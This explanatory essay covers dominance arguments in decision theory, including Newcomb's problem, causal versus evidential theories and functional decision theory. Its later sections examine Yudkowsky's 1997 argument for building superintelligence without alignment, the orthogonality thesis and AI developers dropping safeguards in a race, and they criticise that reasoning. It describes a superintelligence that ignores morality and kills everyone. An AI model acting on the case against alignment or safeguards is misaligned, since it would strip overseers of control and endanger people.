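| | Predictor right | Predictor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in this table. Its states are evidentially independent of the choice, since the predictor is right with probability 0.99 whichever choice she makes. Even Savage's formula, which uses the same probability for a state under both acts, now gives an expected value of 990,000 for taking one box and 11,000 for taking both.

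This argument for taking one box isn't decisive, because the new states depend causally on her choice. If the opaque box is full, taking it alone makes the predictor right and taking both makes the predictor wrong. If it is empty, the reverse is true. Someone who requires states that the agent can't influence will reject this table for the same reason as the smoker's table with the columns "cancer" and "no cancer". Each of the two tables for Newcomb's problem passes one test of independence and fails the other, so redrawing the columns doesn't settle the dispute.

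### Two definitions of causal expected utility

Causal decision theory replaces V with a measure of what an act would bring about. Gibbard and Harper (1978) published its first well-known version in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, building on a suggestion Stalnaker made in a letter to David Lewis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat V as an act's value as news and add a second quantity, U, to measure how effectively the act achieves the agent's goals.

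To calculate U, the agent doesn't ask how probable a state is given that she does A. She asks how probable it is that the state would obtain if she did A. With A □→ S standing for "if I were to do A, then S would obtain", the formula is

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × u(A, S).

Suppose the woman thinks the opaque box is full with probability q. Her choice can't change its contents, so q is also the probability that it would be full if she took one box, and the probability that it would be full if she took both. Then

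U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = U(one box) + 1,000.

Taking both is better by 1,000 for any q, so she doesn't need to know how probable it is that the box is full.

The probabilities in this formula may not add up to one if, as with the untossed coin, there is no fact about what would have happened. Lewis's version, published in 1981, avoids this by using dependency hypotheses. Each one is a full specification of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her available acts. If K stands for such a hypothesis,

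U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K).

Newcomb's problem has two dependency hypotheses: the opaque box is full whatever she takes, or it is empty whatever she takes. The columns of the redrawn smoking table were also dependency hypotheses, such as "cancer only if she smokes". Lewis's formula is in effect Savage's with suitable states, but Lewis's theory itself specifies what makes them suitable. In *Letters from Long Ago*, Rabinowicz recalls that Lewis thought the various causal theories differed mainly in emphasis and formulation, a view Rabinowicz found too ecumenical.

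With this definition, a dominance argument needs only causal independence. Let A strictly dominate B across states that no available act can influence, and suppose that an act and a state together determine the outcome. Each dependency hypothesis then includes exactly one of these states, which holds whatever the agent does. So u(A, K) equals u(A, S) for every K that includes S, and the probabilities of those hypotheses add up to P(S). This gives

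U(A) − U(B) = Σ P(S) × [u(A, S) − u(B, S)].

Every bracket is positive, so U(A) is greater than U(B). The proof for V had the same last step, but it used evidential independence to make the probabilities equal.

Spencer and Wells add that a causally dominant act is certain to turn out better than the alternative would have. If the opaque box is full, the woman gets $1,001,000 by taking both and would have got $1,000,000 by taking one. Ordinary dominance doesn't guarantee this, since a driver who refuses to pay the extortionist and finds the windscreen smashed would have been better off paying.

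### Four combinations of dependence

A state can depend on an act causally, evidentially, in both ways or in neither. In the umbrella example, the state depends on the act in neither way. In the smoking and disarmament examples it depends on the act in both ways, and in Newcomb's problem it depends on the act only evidentially.

Causal dependence without evidential dependence is less familiar, because it requires an influence and a correlation that cancel each other out. Suppose a bitter tea lowers everyone's risk of a disease by 10 percentage points. An undetectable gene raises the risk by 40 points and makes people more likely to drink the tea. Without the tea, the risk is 0.6 for people with the gene and 0.2 for everyone else. If half of the tea drinkers and a quarter of the abstainers have the gene, the risk is 0.3 in both groups.

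Suppose good health has a value of 100 and the bad taste has a value of −1. Skipping the tea is better by 1 whether or not a person gets the disease, and the disease is equally probable given either choice. So Jeffrey's premise is true, and V is higher by 1 for skipping the tea. But drinking it would reduce the risk by 0.1, which is worth 10, so U is higher by 9 for drinking it.

In all these cases V and U have the same d and g. They differ only in Δ, which for V is the difference between two conditional probabilities and for U is the difference the act would make.

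| Dominant act | Δ for V | Δ for U | Act with higher V | Act with higher U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light umbrella instead of heavy | 0 | 0 | Light umbrella | Light umbrella |
| Smoking, if it causes cancer | 0.18 | 0.18 | Abstaining | Abstaining |
| Taking both boxes | 0.98 | 0 | One box | Both boxes |
| Skipping the tea | 0 | 0.1 | Skipping it | Drinking it |

The disarmament case is like the smoking case. Causal and evidential decision theory both favor arming, as long as the leaders' decision gives no further evidence of war. So for most practical decisions, the advocate and the critic of a dominance argument don't need to settle which theory is correct.

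### Fixed contents and the smoking gene

A causalist (a supporter of causal decision theory) can argue for taking both boxes by supposing that the opaque box has no back and that the woman's friend is standing behind it. The friend sees either a million dollars or nothing, and either way hopes the woman will take both boxes. The woman knows this. It would be odd for her to make a choice that a friend who knew all the facts, and cared only about her interests, would be certain to regret. This argument still applies if the predictor is infallible, because someone who takes one box and finds the million has still left $1,000 behind.

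The smoking gene is perhaps a stronger example because it is easy to understand and has no mysterious predictor. In the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested, wrongly, that a gene might explain the link between smoking and cancer by making people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. The dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists "Fisher's smoking gene problem" among the well-known counterexamples to theories like Jeffrey's.

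Suppose the woman who enjoys smoking has the same utilities, and the risks of cancer are still 0.20 for smokers and 0.02 for abstainers, but now the gene causes the whole difference and smoking is harmless. V is still 82 for smoking and 88.2 for abstaining, because it depends only on the utilities and the conditional probabilities. But if she abstains, she gives up a pleasure worth 10 without lowering her risk of cancer.

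Pruss (2025), in *An odd decision theory*, simplifies the example further, to a gene that causes a horrible death and also makes people very likely to choose one flavour of ice cream. Maximizing V would mean always choosing the other flavour, however much worse it tasted, which Pruss calls silly. Causalists criticize such choices as "managing the news", which Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, explains as favouring acts that bring good news about the world even when those acts make the world worse.

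A statistician would call the gene a confounder, a common cause that makes two things correlated. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses this idea to define both theories with a system of equations, one for each variable. One equation determines who has the gene, another who smokes given their genes, and another who gets cancer. V compares people who smoke with people who don't. To calculate U, Sjölander deletes the equation for who smokes, sets everyone to "smoke" and then everyone to "abstain", and leaves the other equations unchanged. The same number of people have the gene in both cases and, if smoking is harmless, the same number get cancer.

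### Why one-boxers end up richer

The main argument for taking one box is that, among many people who face the predictor, those who take one box leave with $990,000 on average and those who take both leave with $11,000. One-boxers ask the others, "Why ain'cha rich?" According to the dialogue *Newcomb University*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed compares the certainty that one-boxing will enrich us to the certainty that fire burns. *The philosopher's paradox* lists other philosophers who favor one box, including Dummett, who also wrote about the fatalist in the air raid.

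Spencer and Wells reply that one-boxers and two-boxers choose in different circumstances. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains $1,001,000, while two-boxers nearly always choose in one that contains $1,000. Each two-boxer takes all the money in the room, and each one-boxer leaves $1,000. So the one-boxers are richer because their rooms contained more money, and they would have been richer still if they had taken both boxes.

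This is a good answer about a single choice, but it makes being known to hold causal decision theory a disadvantage. Some causalists accept this. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the view that rational people should prepare for the problem by developing a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box will be irrational when they choose. Preparing differs from choosing because a disposition acquired before the prediction can cause the predictor to fill the box.

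Sjölander complains that philosophers often claim one theory does better than another without defining what it means to do well, and proposes measuring a theory by the results of getting a whole population to follow it. In such a test on Newcomb's problem, persuading people to take one box would make them richer if it happened before the predictor examined them, but would cost each of them $1,000 if it happened after the predictor had filled the boxes.

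One-boxers also dispute the causalist's use of "if". *Two-boxing is irrational* argues that a person who hasn't yet decided has very good reason to say, "If I were to two-box, I would only get $1,000," because she gives that result a high probability given that she two-boxes. On this reading of the conditional, Gibbard and Harper's own formula would favor one-boxing. Causalists therefore exclude "backtracking" conditionals, in which one supposes a different choice and infers that the earlier prediction would have been different too. They have good reason to exclude them, since the choice doesn't cause the prediction, but one-boxers can fairly reply that the ordinary use of "if" doesn't require this exclusion.

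Ahmed has also devised a case in which the causalist can't blame bad luck. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | win 10 | lose 1 |
| Bet 2 | win 1 | lose 10 |

Bet 1 is better by 9 in each column, and nobody can influence the past. But if she is certain that the past determines what she does, she knows that she will lose 1 if she takes Bet 1 and win 1 if she takes Bet 2. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem can hope that the predictor has made a mistake, but her certainty leaves no room for a similar hope here.

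A causalist could refuse to treat this as a dominance argument, because two of the cells are impossible. Nobody can take Bet 1, for example, in a world whose past caused her to take Bet 2. Horty's independence condition rules out such tables, and Spencer and Wells require every state to be compatible with every act. This answer avoids the bad advice, but the causalist still needs some other reason to take Bet 2. She can't get one from the idea that only the effects of her choice matter, since P is about the past.

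### A predictor that could exist

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disagrees with Ahmed's claim that Newcomb's problem "never has faced and never will face any real person". A reliability slightly above 0.5005 would be enough for V and U to conflict, and Neal argues that a predictor could reach it with ordinary statistics. The predictor might record a participant's age, place of birth and grades in various courses, and check how people with similar records have chosen. The predictor then fills the boxes, and the participant gets plenty of time to think in another room.

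With a reliability of 0.6, for example, taking one box has a V of 600,000 and taking both has a V of 401,000. Neal expects readers to agree that it is rational to take both anyway. Giving up $1,000 because people who take one box tend to have grown up in the right town does seem as pointless as choosing ice cream to avoid a gene.

People who take one box from the near-perfect predictor but would take both from the statistical predictor can't be maximizing V, since V favors one box in both versions. They may think that near-perfect accuracy indicates a closer connection between the choice and the prediction than any survey could. Neal agrees and treats such predictors separately.

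### The tickle defence

Some defenders of V say that causalists miscalculate it. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a person who reflects on her own motives will find that V favors smoking in the gene case and taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The argument is known as the tickle defence, after the idea that the gene must work through a feeling the smoker can notice, such as a craving.

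Suppose 22 percent of people with the craving get cancer, whether or not they smoke, and 1 percent of people without it do. Smokers as a group have a risk of about 0.20 because roughly nine in ten of them have the craving, and abstainers have a risk of about 0.02 because only one in twenty do. A woman who notices the craving in herself already has the bad news. Her risk is 0.22 if she smokes and 0.22 if she doesn't, so

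V(smoke) = 0.22 × 10 + 0.78 × 100 = 80.2

V(abstain) = 0.22 × 0 + 0.78 × 90 = 70.2.

Smoking is now better by 10, the same margin as under U. The craving is said to screen off the act from the disease because, once she knows about the craving, the act provides no further evidence about the disease. Evidential independence therefore also holds, so Jeffrey's version of the dominance argument is sound.

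The defence depends on the agent's being able to find the relevant cause by introspection. It fails if the gene affects her choice in a way she can't detect, or if she is mistaken about how strong her craving is. It also fails in Newcomb's problem as Neal defines it. Neal requires that nothing the participant knows, including any initial inclination to take one box, should change how likely she thinks the predictor is to be right given her choice. Noticing her inclination therefore leaves her choice just as informative about the prediction as before.

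In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger defends a modest version of the idea. He models deliberation as a process in which the agent's beliefs change as she thinks, and argues that, if the process is understood adequately, she can break the correlation between the states and her acts. This may help Jeffrey's theory with people who deliberate in that way, but the smoking gene case was supposed to be a problem for anyone with the stated probabilities.

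### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Newcomb's problem persuaded Jeffrey that the best act isn't always the one with the highest V. In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he proposed that an agent should choose a ratifiable act, one that still looks best to her supposing she has decided to do it. Skyrms defines ratifiability using U(B | A), the causal expected utility of B calculated with the probabilities the agent would have if she learned that she was going to do A. An act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

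If the woman has decided to take one box, she is 99 percent sure that it is full. Taking it is then worth 990,000, but taking both would be worth 0.99 × 1,001,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 991,000, so she would want to change her mind. If she has decided to take both, taking both is worth 11,000 and taking one would be worth 10,000, so she has no reason to reconsider, and taking both is the only ratifiable choice.

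In other cases, more than one act passes the test, or none does. Skyrms describes a nice demon who predicts an agent's choice perfectly and rewards her for making it, with 1 for the first act and 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. If she has settled on the first, she is certain that the demon has arranged a reward for that act only, so switching would get her nothing. A mean demon punishes whichever act he has predicted, by 50 for the first and 100 for the second. Neither act is then ratifiable, because deciding on either one makes the other look better.

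Jeffrey's theory also still needed causal judgments after ratifiability was added. Skyrms's definition requires states that the agent can't influence, and someone has to identify them before applying the test. Defenders had hoped that V and U would at least agree by the time an agent finished deliberating. The nice demon is a counterexample, because when the agent is about to do the first act, the second still has a V of 2, but its U has fallen to 0. Skyrms proves that no coherent model of deliberation in which the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously can make V and U agree in every case.

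U and V are easier to reconcile in Newcomb's problem itself. If the woman knows in advance that she will maximize U, she is certain that she will take both boxes. The probability of a full box given that she takes only one is then undefined, so V can no longer favor taking one box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jeffrey's later work still uses principles that don't mention causes.

### Counterexamples to causal dominance

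The mean demon case also seems to raise a problem for causalists. If deciding on an act is evidence that another would have been better, an agent who maximizes U may have no stable plan. Spencer and Wells, who favor taking both boxes, use a case of this kind to argue that it can be rational to choose a causally dominated act.

An agent can press a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box of that colour. A predictor who wants to frustrate her has predicted which box she will choose, left it empty and put $100 in the other. She gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. But the predictor has scanned only half of her brain, and is 90 percent reliable about right-handed presses and only 50 percent reliable about left-handed ones.

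The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so pressing either button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing the same button with the left, whichever box holds the money. Both left-handed acts are therefore causally dominated. But a right-handed press wins the $100 only 10 percent of the time, for an average of $15 with the bonus, while a left-handed press averages $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that the agent should use her left hand.

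A causalist may object that this repeats the argument from richer one-boxers. The reply is that here everyone chooses in a room with the same $105, so left-handers can't owe their success to better rooms. The cases also differ in what the agent can know. If she plans to press the white button with her right hand, she becomes confident that the money is in the black box, and if she switches to black, she becomes confident that it is in the white box. So she can't both know what she will do and believe that it maximizes U. In Newcomb's problem, she can know that she will take both boxes and that doing so gets her more than taking one would.

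Spencer and Wells base a new argument for two-boxing on this difference. They argue that an agent should choose the act that will in fact turn out best if she can know which act that is, and can still know it on the supposition that she chooses it. Taking both boxes meets this condition, so the argument doesn't need a general dominance principle. Their case against that principle is persuasive, but a determined causalist can still insist that the left-hander gives up $5 whichever button she presses.

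Predictors like this can also make causalists lose money on average. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine a seller who offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't take, and her predictions are 75 percent reliable. At least one box must contain $3, so the buyer has to give one of them a probability of at least one half of containing it. According to U, that box is worth at least $1.50, which is more than its price. But whichever box he buys will contain $3 only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average.

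We may not be able to repair dominance reasoning and keep everything that made it attractive. Gallow argues in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* that no plausible theory can satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle unless its advice can change as the agent makes up her mind.

### The prisoner's dilemma with a twin

In the prisoner's dilemma, two people who can't communicate each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose the second player is the first's psychological twin, who thinks about such problems in the same way. The utilities below are the first player's.

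| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

If the twins make the same choice 99 percent of the time, cooperating has a V of 1.98 and defecting a V of 1.02. But neither can influence the other, so U favors defecting by 1. Gibbard and Harper, and also Lewis, observed that this is Newcomb's problem with the twin's act in place of the contents of the box. Two causalists will usually get 1 each, and two followers of Jeffrey will usually get 2 each. Each causalist can say that, given what the other did, she would have got even less by cooperating.

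Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory, in 2017. *Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test* summarizes it as the view that an agent chooses the output of the kind of algorithm she is, and that the predictor modeled the same algorithm. An algorithm is a procedure that always gives the same answer to the same question, like long division. Two calculators that both use long division don't influence each other, but they can't give different answers to the same problem. According to LessWrong's *Newcomb's Problem*, an agent should decide as though she were choosing her algorithm's answer, which affects both the prediction and her own act.

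A twin who follows exactly the same procedure as the agent will cooperate if it returns "cooperate" and defect if it returns "defect". The agent therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so the theory favors cooperating. For the same reason, it favors taking one box if the predictor works by running the agent's decision procedure. It agrees with causal decision theory about the smoking gene, because the gene doesn't run the smoker's decision procedure. In the formula d − Δg, the relevant shift is now the difference between a state's probability if the procedure returns one answer and its probability if the procedure returns the other. A dominance argument would need states that are independent of the procedure's answer, wherever the procedure is run.

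Neal reaches the same verdict about very accurate predictors using only ordinary causation. He argues that near-perfect prediction would require simulating a participant's thoughts. On a functionalist view of the mind, in which the right pattern of processing is enough for consciousness, that simulation would be conscious too, so a participant can't tell whether she is the real one or the simulated one. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely and cares only about how much the real participant gets. If she is the simulation, choosing one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she is real, choosing one box costs her $1,000. Choosing one box is better by 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500, so causal decision theory favors it. Her choice may be taking place before the predictor fills the box, so the contents are not causally independent of it.

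Functional decision theory doesn't require the participant to doubt who she is, but it does require an account of when two processes count as the same procedure. Two copies of a program clearly do, but it is much less clear whether two people do. Human twins have different memories and get distracted at different moments. Even if they choose alike 99 percent of the time, the reason might be shared reasoning or a shared temperament, which works more like the gene. If they share only a temperament, the functional theorist may have to defect. *Can you control the past?* argues for accepting some "acausal control" over things one doesn't cause, but warns that this leads into "strange and uncertain territory".

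## Yudkowsky's 1997 argument for building superintelligence without alignment

Newcomb's problem is difficult because the player's choice is evidence about the contents of a box it can't affect. In the late 1990s, long before he worked on functional decision theory, Eliezer Yudkowsky used a dominance argument that doesn't have this difficulty. Its two states are that life has meaning and that it has none, and nobody's choice affects which is true or gives evidence about it. The argument still fails because it omits a third state and may assign the wrong payoffs to one of the two it includes.

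Yudkowsky concluded that people should build a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, as soon as they can. In his view, they didn't need to spend time on what researchers now call alignment, which means making sure that an AI has goals people would want it to have.

Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructs his 1997 argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, every outcome has a utility of zero, so this possibility drops out of any expected utility calculation. We can therefore act as if life has a meaning. Humans are still arguing about what it is, so finding out probably takes a superintelligence, which will then do what is right. Someone who objects that it would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right, or that nothing is right, in which case building it isn't wrong.

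Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory, says he doesn't trust it, and refused to reread his old writings. But his mailing list posts from the time support it. In February 1997, he put the chance that the search for a meaning of life would succeed at between 20 and 70 percent (Yudkowsky, 1997). He argued that people could always give up later if they discovered that life had no meaning, but would look foolish if they gave up first and it turned out to have one. Yudkowsky (1999) begins *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* by declaring that humanity's role is to become or create its successors. By then he had defended the full argument on the list against the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

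### The table

The utilities here are illustrative. "Align first" means working on alignment for some years before building superintelligence, which risks humanity destroying itself in the meantime.

| | Life has a meaning | Life has no meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 |
| Align first | 90 | 0 |

Building now is better in the first column and equal in the second, so it weakly dominates. If life has a meaning with probability p, the difference in expected utility is

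p × (100 − 90) + (1 − p) × (0 − 0) = 10p.

This is positive for any p above zero, so someone almost certain that life is meaningless should still build now. In the more formal version that Yudkowsky (1999) posted to the list, the two states are that some goal has a nonzero value and that every goal has a value of zero. He thought an AI that started with no goals could follow the same reasoning and would act as if the first state were true. He therefore saw no need to give it values, and he worried that values programmers imposed might conflict with the ones it worked out and drive it insane.

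The argument passes Jeffrey's test, since the probability that life has a meaning is the same whichever act people choose. It also passes the causal test. A possible exception is the February 1997 post, which describes engineering a meaning instead of discovering one. In that version, building a superintelligence would make the first column more probable, but this would only strengthen the argument because the outcomes in that column are better.

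### A superintelligence that ignores what is right

Yudkowsky came close to noticing the missing state himself. In December 1998, he wrote in *Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?* that if superintelligences aren't bound by morality, "we have a REAL problem", but that he saw no way of finding out whether they are except by trying (Yudkowsky, 1998). Bostrom answered, in a message that Yudkowsky quotes, that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent being might recognise what is good, but that whether it acts accordingly depends on how much it cares. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into it.

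In the table below, the first column is divided according to what a superintelligence would do if nobody had worked on its goals.

| | Some things are right, and it would do them | Some things are right, but it wouldn't do them | Nothing is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Align first | 90 | 60 | 0 |

The 60 is an average that allows for the chance that alignment fails. Building now is still better by 10 in the first column, but it is worse by 160 in the second, so it no longer dominates. Assuming that some things are right, building now has the higher expected utility only if the probability that a superintelligence would ignore them is below 1/17, or about 6 percent. Building one to find out is a poor plan, because if it does ignore them, it may kill everyone.

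Yudkowsky disputed whether alignment would help. He wrote that a rigid definition of "human" might lead an AI to keep people alive forever in misery, and he gave constraints on an AI only a 1 percent chance of bringing about a paradise where the alternative was extermination. If alignment has a 1 percent chance of an outcome worth 90 and otherwise leads to −100, the 60 in the table becomes −98.1. Building now is then better unless a superintelligence has more than an 84 percent chance of ignoring what is right. If failed attempts are worse than extinction, as he feared, building now may dominate again. But he would then be relying on an estimate of how well alignment works, which his original argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

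Yudkowsky (1999) also defined "objective morality" in a way that seems to remove the middle column. He meant an unknown thing that roughly corresponds to human goals and that motivates superintelligences, so if nothing motivates them in this way, there is no objective morality. But this definition only moves the dangerous case into the "no meaning" column, which now includes worlds where torture is wrong and a superintelligence tortures people anyway. It is hard to see why every act should have equal value in that column.

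By March 1999, Yudkowsky's AI design no longer depended on objective morality. The AI only had to assume that one option in each choice was "most correct". That assumption didn't determine whether people would survive the option it chose.

### Whether anything is at stake if life has no meaning

Yudkowsky's later criticism of the argument begins with the zeros. He had thought of utility as an amount of inherent value, so that a meaningless life had none. But the argument would work equally well if everything in the column were worth 100, because a column makes no difference to the choice when both acts have the same value in it.

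Bostrom (1999) doubted this a year before Yudkowsky did. He summarised the argument as "Nothing to lose, but you might have something to win" and objected to both parts. If we know nothing about objective values, for all we know looking for them is horribly bad, so building now might be the worse act in the first column. And what is rational for someone depends on her present preferences, whether or not there are objective values. If she would rather spend her life playing computer games, that is rational for her. Fabulich (1998) had similarly argued on the list that people's own concerns give them a direction even without an objective morality.

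Bostrom (1998) argued that we do know something about what is right. He wrote that everyone on the list knew that torturing innocent people for slight amusement is wrong, and that if waiting a year would greatly improve everyone's chances of survival, waiting would probably be right too. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence would respect any such obligation on its own, and that delay gave humanity more time to destroy itself. The first of these replies again assumes that the middle column is empty.

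If people's preference for staying alive counts even when nothing is right, then in the second column of the original table, where life has no meaning, building now might be worth −50 and aligning first 30. With those values, aligning first is the better choice if the probability that life has no meaning is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. Yudkowsky's 1997 odds left at least a 30 percent chance that the search for a meaning would fail. If failure puts people in the second column, he should have worked on alignment.

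### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

In *That Tiny Note of Discord*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls first noticing a problem with the argument in 2000, when it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life is meaningless. His reply was that if nothing is right, respecting their preference isn't right either.

But he kept thinking about it. People with this preference had a reason to oppose his project and support one that would respect their wishes. If life did have a meaning, the conflict would make it harder to get the right things done. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding his institute and would probably prefer not to die in either case. Yudkowsky didn't want to take money from someone who might regret giving it.

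This reasoning doesn't require him to change the zeros in the second column, the premise that had led him to his old conclusion. A third act would be to build a superintelligence with a fallback morality that applies only if it finds no meaning. By his own assumptions, the fallback makes no difference in the second column, but it wins people's cooperation in the first. If that cooperation is worth more than the time it takes to write the fallback, building with it weakly dominates building without it.

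In a September 2000 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky said that, unlike two years earlier, he thought programmers could give an AI default goals in case there is no "meaning of life". He had expected to fix a small flaw, but writing a fallback morality meant working out in detail how to specify values to a machine. He credits this work, more than his reasons for starting it, with changing his views. In 2001 he published *Creating Friendly AI*, more than 270 pages on building an AI with good goals, and a few months later he called the FAQ "a bit obsolete" in comparison.

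### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom later defended the orthogonality thesis, which implies that the missing column is possible. According to the thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake). A superintelligence could then master everything humans have written about ethics and still want only to make paperclips. The thesis is only about what is possible, so it doesn't settle how probable the middle column is.

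Bostrom illustrates it with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to those on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar, so it isn't clear what mistake greater intelligence would correct.

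A 2023 essay on an online forum uses the same man to argue against the thesis. If he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week doesn't matter. Likewise, a superintelligence able to discover mathematical truths should discover that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and then pursue pleasure. One commenter replied that reasoning makes beliefs more coherent, but coherent values can still be bad, so an agent that starts with bad values may never reach the truth. The author thinks reasoning can do more than this, and gives the thesis a probability of about one half.

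The essay's argument depends on moral realism, the view that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. The author is 85 percent confident that realism is true, and for the other 15 percent uses Yudkowsky's old reasoning that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it isn't bad if everyone dies. The author gives this reasoning a 50 percent chance of being wrong, so the probability that realism is false and the reasoning is wrong is 0.15 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent. The author then treats the remaining 92.5 percent as the probability that realism is true.

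That last step is a mistake, because the reasoning could at most show that we should act as if realism were true, not that realism is more probable. A superintelligence can discover moral facts only if there are some, so the relevant figure for predicting its behaviour is still 85 percent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has criticised this kind of reasoning at length, warns against the same confusion. Someone who really assumed that realism was true would expect to win any bet on it, even after watching a friend lose one.

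### The moral-realism wager

Tomasik, in *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails*, writes the general argument as a formula and mentions Yudkowsky's version of 1997. If P is the probability of moral realism, the expected value of an act is

P × (value if realism is true) + (1 − P) × 0.

Tomasik first thought realism too confused to bet on, like a square circle. But in a survey he cites, 56.4 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned towards it, so he grants that a modest person should give it some probability. He then applies the same modesty to the claim that nothing matters if realism is false. Most people who reject realism still think that things matter, so a modest person should also allow that they may be right, which makes the second term more than zero.

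William MacAskill raised a different problem with the zero in 2013. If there are no moral facts, acts have no moral value at all, rather than a value of zero. A sum with an undefined term is undefined, so the formula can't be used to choose between acts.

Carlsmith tests the wager with bets. An angel who knows the truth offers you $100 if there are moral facts over and above the facts of nature. If there are none, she will burn you, your family and a hundred children alive. Someone who gives such facts a probability of 1 percent, and is sure that nothing matters without them, should accept, because the expected payoff is $1 and, on their view, the burning would not matter.

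A less extreme believer might assign a 10 percent probability to these facts existing, 1 percent to things mattering without them, and 89 percent to nothing mattering. The angel now offers two buttons. One saves a single life if the facts exist, and the other saves N lives if they don't. The first saves an expected 0.1 lives that matter and the second 0.01 × N, so this person prefers the first whenever N is below 10. When N is nine, they choose a 10 percent chance of saving one person over a 90 percent chance of saving nine.

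Carlsmith would refuse the first bet and press the second button, and he hopes that people who endorse the wager will reconsider it after thinking about such cases. He points out that the absence of moral facts is different from a moral fact that we should be indifferent to everything. If there are no moral facts, nothing forbids us from caring about the children, and most of us still would.

The strongest answer for the wager is that caring isn't a reason. One reader of Carlsmith's essay gives the example of someone who untangles a trapped deer because she wants it to go free. If there are no reasons of any kind, her wish is no more a reason to free the deer than to read *Hamlet*. A decision is an attempt to do what one has reason to do, so it isn't arbitrary for the defender to set aside a possibility in which there are no reasons.

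Another commenter's example makes people's reluctance to accept the angel's bets look less reliable as evidence. Suppose the angel will kill your family if all outcomes are equally good, and will otherwise do nothing. Accepting is then exactly as good as refusing, whether or not all outcomes are equally good, yet most people would want to refuse. Carlsmith admits that this reluctance is harder to justify, and says he would accept this bet if he had to, though not the others.

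Tomasik allows that the wager may work for someone who cares only about the moral truth, but doubts that many people do. If eating babies turned out to be morally required, most people would probably refuse. This is a good reply to people who endorse the wager without having thought through what it could commit them to, but a determined defender can accept that they should do even this if morality requires it.

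Even that defender can't use the wager to justify skipping alignment, because the wager removes only the column where nothing is right. In the middle column, some things are right, and the superintelligence kills everyone even though that may well be wrong.

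## Competing AI developers: dropping safeguards because rivals might

An AI company deciding whether to keep its safeguards is uncertain about what its rivals will do, and rivals can react to its decision. This differs from uncertainty about whether life has a meaning, which no decision about building a superintelligence could change.

Suppose a company is considering dropping costly safeguards, such as pausing development until it has tested a new model thoroughly. If its rival keeps its safeguards, the company gains a lead by dropping its own. If the rival drops its safeguards, the company falls behind by keeping its own. So it seems that the company should drop its safeguards either way.

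| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Drop safeguards | 90 | 30 |
| Keep safeguards | 80 | 20 |

Dropping safeguards is better by 10 in each column, so it strictly dominates keeping them. The company is also much better off if the rival keeps its safeguards, because a careless rival may overtake it or cause a disaster that harms everyone. If the rival's values are the same, both companies will drop their safeguards and get 30 each, when they could have had 80 each by keeping them, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

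### Who argues this way

Two critics of this reasoning, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), give the clearest statement of it as a dominance argument in *Against racing to AGI*. They reconstruct the view that a country, usually the United States, should hurry to build AGI before its competitors do. By AGI they mean AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. In their table, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is then the dominant strategy for both. Their table concerns the speed of national programmes, though they take racing to involve sacrificing some safety. The table for developers above is also a reconstruction.

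People who defend racing, or explain why they can't slow down, usually discuss only the right-hand column. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe the worry that if one firm slows down, "a rival will press ahead", and find versions of it in writings by Marc Andreessen, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Tyler Cowen. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave a similar reason for rewriting its safety policy in February 2026. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

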